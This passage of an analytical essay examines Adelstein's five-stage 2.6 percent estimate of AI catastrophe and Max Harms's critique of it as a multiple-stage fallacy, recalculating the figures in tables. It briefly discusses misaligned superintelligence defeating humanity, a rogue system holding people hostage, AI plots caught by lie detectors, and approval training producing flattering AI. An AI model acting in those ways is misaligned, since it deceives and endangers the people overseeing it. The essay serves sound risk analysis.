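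His stages are five things that could prevent a catastrophe, so a catastrophe happens only if all five fail.

| | What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing above has | Chance that it fails | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
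| 4 | A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5 | The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find his result reassuring, since it implies that a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident is. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain. He points out that if each of five stages has a 90 percent chance of failing to prevent doom, the overall chance of doom is only 59 percent, and at 80 percent per stage it is about a third.

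Adelstein grants that people can make almost any event sound improbable by splitting it into enough stages and applying some "faux modesty" to each. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. He denies committing the fallacy because he is "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He says that anyone who saw Trump pass Silver's first three stages should have expected him to pass the rest. He thinks AI is different because, even if people have built misaligned agents and had no warning, there is nothing like a guarantee that everyone dies.

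Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He agrees that reasoning in stages can be useful and that Adelstein avoids the most obvious errors. But he argues that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it, and he finds all three of the faults Yudkowsky describes in Adelstein's estimate.

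### Arguments used twice

Harms's most specific complaint is about stage 3, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Adelstein's reasons for hope there include using reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to direct the systems' drives and training them in many different environments, but he had already relied on both in stage 2.

The new items on his list are hopes that AI will help with alignment research and that researchers will learn to read a model's thoughts from its internal workings and build lie detectors for AI. Harms doubts these too, but his objections are about how the techniques work. People would have to check research done by an assistant they can't trust, and catching a system in a plot doesn't tell anyone how to fix it.

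Harms first thought stage 2 was only about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A commenter called 1a3orn suggested that Adelstein meant current alignment methods in general, and Adelstein confirmed this when Harms asked. This somewhat weakens Harms's attack on stage 2, much of which concerned the faults of RLHF, but it strengthens his complaint about stage 3, because the more methods have failed by then, the fewer remain to try.

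If Adelstein had given stage 3 a 40 percent chance of success instead of 70, his total would have doubled to 5.2 percent. If stage 3 added no protection, the total would be 8.6 percent.

Adelstein notes that people he respects put the risk at 10, 20 or 33 percent, but replies that taking "the outside view on each step" still leaves a lot of uncertainty about many of the steps. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without going into its details. Harms objects to this reply too. He imagines a forecaster who splits the next hundred years into single years. She knows nothing about 2093 in particular, so she gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence that year, and the same for every other year. Together, her estimates imply a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

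The forecaster in this example and Adelstein both count one general doubt at every stage, as Carlsmith may also have done, although doing so raises the risk estimate in the example and lowers Adelstein's. Adelstein doesn't say how much he took off for this doubt, so nobody can correct for it as precisely as for a repeated argument.

### A warning that comes too late

Stage 4 is in the wrong place. Stage 1 is about whether people will ever build superintelligence. Adelstein told Harms that it runs "till the very distant future", and he counts a global ban among the reasons people might never build it. A near miss can prevent superintelligence only if it happens before people build it. Harms objects that stage 4 requires an AI strong enough to be superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch. Adelstein's explanation is coherent, but it is mostly about weaker systems that misbehave earlier,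 so it belongs in stage 1.

Moving it there needn't change the total. On Adelstein's numbers, a near miss saves humanity in about 5 percent of all cases. He could raise the chance that nobody builds superintelligence from 10 to 15 percent, adjust the other stages to match and still get 2.6 percent. Harms would prefer this arrangement even if Adelstein still thought a ban fairly likely, because the book doesn't claim that people are bound to build superintelligence.

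Harms does think 60 percent is far too high, and he argues for this in stages himself. An AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Adelstein's own arithmetic that five steps at 80 percent each come to about a third. But people who have noticed the danger, united and won are much more likely to agree on a ban than people in general, so Harms needs to condition each step on the earlier ones, as he asks Adelstein to do. To reach 60 percent, each step must have a probability of about 90 percent given the ones before it. Listing five steps doesn't show that this is too optimistic, though it may well be.

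Harms's doubts about how people would behave carry more weight. Adelstein cites the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Harms answers that plants kept running, more disasters followed, and countries are still building new plants. After an attack with an AI-made bioweapon, Harms expects governments to shut down civilian research and spend heavily on their own projects, racing one another. When Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, Adelstein suggested an AI's first murder or a long-running criminal enterprise. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was neither, so it hardly tests this stage.

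### Fewer stages

Harms asks why stages 2 and 3 are separate, since both are about whether alignment works. He suggests merging them into one stage with a 91 percent chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). This doesn't change Adelstein's total, but 91 percent sounds much bolder than two estimates of 70 percent. As Harms points out, success means solving the problem in time and getting the solution into every AI that matters, even if safer systems are slower or more expensive. A reader who accepted both 70 percent estimates might give the merged stage only 80 percent, which would raise the total to 5.8 percent.

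Someone who answered 50 percent at all five stages would get 3.1 percent, which is close to Adelstein's figure. But he puts the chance of continuing toward doom at 90 percent for one stage and only 30 percent for two others. Squaring his odds at each stage, the correction for timidity used earlier on Carlsmith's numbers, lowers his total to 0.7 percent. If he was reluctant to sound sure, that reluctance raised his estimate of the risk.

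Harms would rather use just two stages. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and the second is that things might still be fine if they do. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom given superintelligence below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed.

Adelstein's numbers give 2.9 percent on that condition (2.6 divided by 0.9), but this includes cases where a near miss prompts a shutdown. If nobody could shut the systems down, his numbers give 7.2 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8), which is above Harms's minimum. The 7.2 percent is also closer to what the book's title is about. So Adelstein's estimate looks complacent partly because he hopes people will stop in time, which is what Harms's colleagues at MIRI are working for.

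### What the five stages leave out

Harms names several routes to catastrophe that the stages don't cover. People could misuse an AI that obeys them. Humanity could gradually lose its place to AI systems without any single disaster, or be driven to give up what makes it human in order to compete. There are also the routes nobody has thought of.

Adelstein accounts for misuse separately. He gives about 8 percent to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment, so his overall figure for AI is around 10 percent. Harms acknowledges this, but argues that the book's title applies whether everyone dies by mistake or through misuse.

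A single rogue system is a more damaging example. Harms paraphrased stage 2 as succeeding if the large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned, and Adelstein accepted this as accurate. But one unaligned system might still hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill all organic life. Adelstein's calculation treats every world where alignment mostly works as safe, and by his numbers those are 82 percent of all worlds. A 3 percent chance of this kind of disaster in those worlds would add about 2.5 percentage points to his total, almost doubling it.

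Missing routes are therefore a bigger problem for Adelstein than for Carlsmith. Carlsmith's premises exclude cases where AI is weaker, less wanted or easier to make safe, while Adelstein's exclude some where the world is full of superintelligent agents.

One commenter on Harms's post defended estimates like Adelstein's by arguing that if doom requires several things to go wrong, survival requires only one of them to go right, which makes the argument for survival disjunctive. That holds only if each item on the list would be enough by itself to prevent doom. Aligning most AI systems, for example, wouldn't be enough if a single rogue system could still cause doom.

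### How far Harms's objections could raise the total

Harms gives no probabilities of his own for the five stages and dislikes arguing about such numbers. But his objections suggest changes to Adelstein's estimate. The table shows the effect of each change separately and then of all of them together.

| Change to Adelstein's numbers | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Stage 5: AI systems could certainly defeat humanity | 3.2% |
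| Stage 4: a near miss saves humanity a third of the time | 4.3% |
| Stage 3: better alignment methods add nothing | 8.6% |
| All three changes | 18% |
| Stages 1, 3, 4 and 5 all offer no protection | 30% |

Most of these changes involve claims about the world as well as about Adelstein's method. Only the repeated arguments in stage 3 are clearly an error in his reasoning, and even there, the 8.6 percent figure is right only if lie detectors, help from AI and everything else new on his list are worthless.

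As the last row shows, someone much more worried than Adelstein could reject everything he says about the other four stages and still get only a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, if they accept that ordinary training has a 70 percent chance of working. To get a higher figure without adding new routes to catastrophe, they have to argue that training is less likely to work.

In February 2026 Adelstein debated Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50 percent and hosts a podcast on the subject. According to the notes to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira raised the multiple-stage fallacy early on, but they spent only about seven minutes of nearly two and a half hours on it. Much of the rest was about whether current training will keep working. Adelstein takes its success so far as evidence that AI systems will stay compliant. Shapira thinks companies are building "goal engines",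 powerful planners wrapped in friendly personalities, and doubts that the friendliness will last. He later commented on Harms's post that Harms had identified what was wrong with the stages, which he hadn't managed to do himself.

Harms and Adelstein disagree about training in much the same way. Adelstein compares it to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another, and he says that existing models are nice and friendly. Harms thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. He argues that training on human approval teaches a system to say what people want to hear, so slaveholders who used it would get an AI that argued for slavery. Adelstein told Harms that the models were "not really" nice so much as not agentic, which is a sizeable concession because stage 2 is about agents.

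1a3orn replied that a safe AI needs principles good enough to act well in the job people give it and to avoid irreversible mistakes, but doesn't have to get all of ethics right. Harms partly agreed, though he wants a higher standard for systems that might gain a lot of power. He said Adelstein's faith in RLHF was probably their "least tractable disagreement".

### Adelstein and Carlsmith compared

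Carlsmith took more precautions than Adelstein, such as reworking the argument with fewer premises and allowing for scenarios he had left out. Adelstein stated his probabilities conditionally and explained why he thought the charge didn't apply, but he didn't recalculate the total with different stages. He did correct individual numbers. When he learned that advanced models could probably run on an ordinary PC, he raised the chance that AI would be able to defeat humanity from 70 to 80 percent, which moved his total from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

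Harms also made a more specific case than Carlsmith's critics did, pointing to particular arguments in stage 3 that Adelstein had already used. Soares had worried about how many stages Carlsmith used and which side had to meet all the conditions, and Yudkowsky's complaint about agentic AI in 2025 rested on a misreading. Adelstein's review also has no equivalent of Carlsmith's footnote about lowering the probability of his alignment premise when he dropped the one about incentives.

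If AI systems are misaligned, Adelstein gives a 32 percent chance of catastrophe (0.4 × 0.8), higher than the 25 percent implied by the last three premises of Carlsmith's report. He is more optimistic than Carlsmith only about alignment, where he gives a 9 percent chance of failure and Carlsmith gave his alignment premise 40 percent. The comparison is rough, because Adelstein is discussing superintelligence and Carlsmith's APS systems can be much weaker. Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed most about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, but even if AI were certain to win, Adelstein's total would rise by less than one percentage point.
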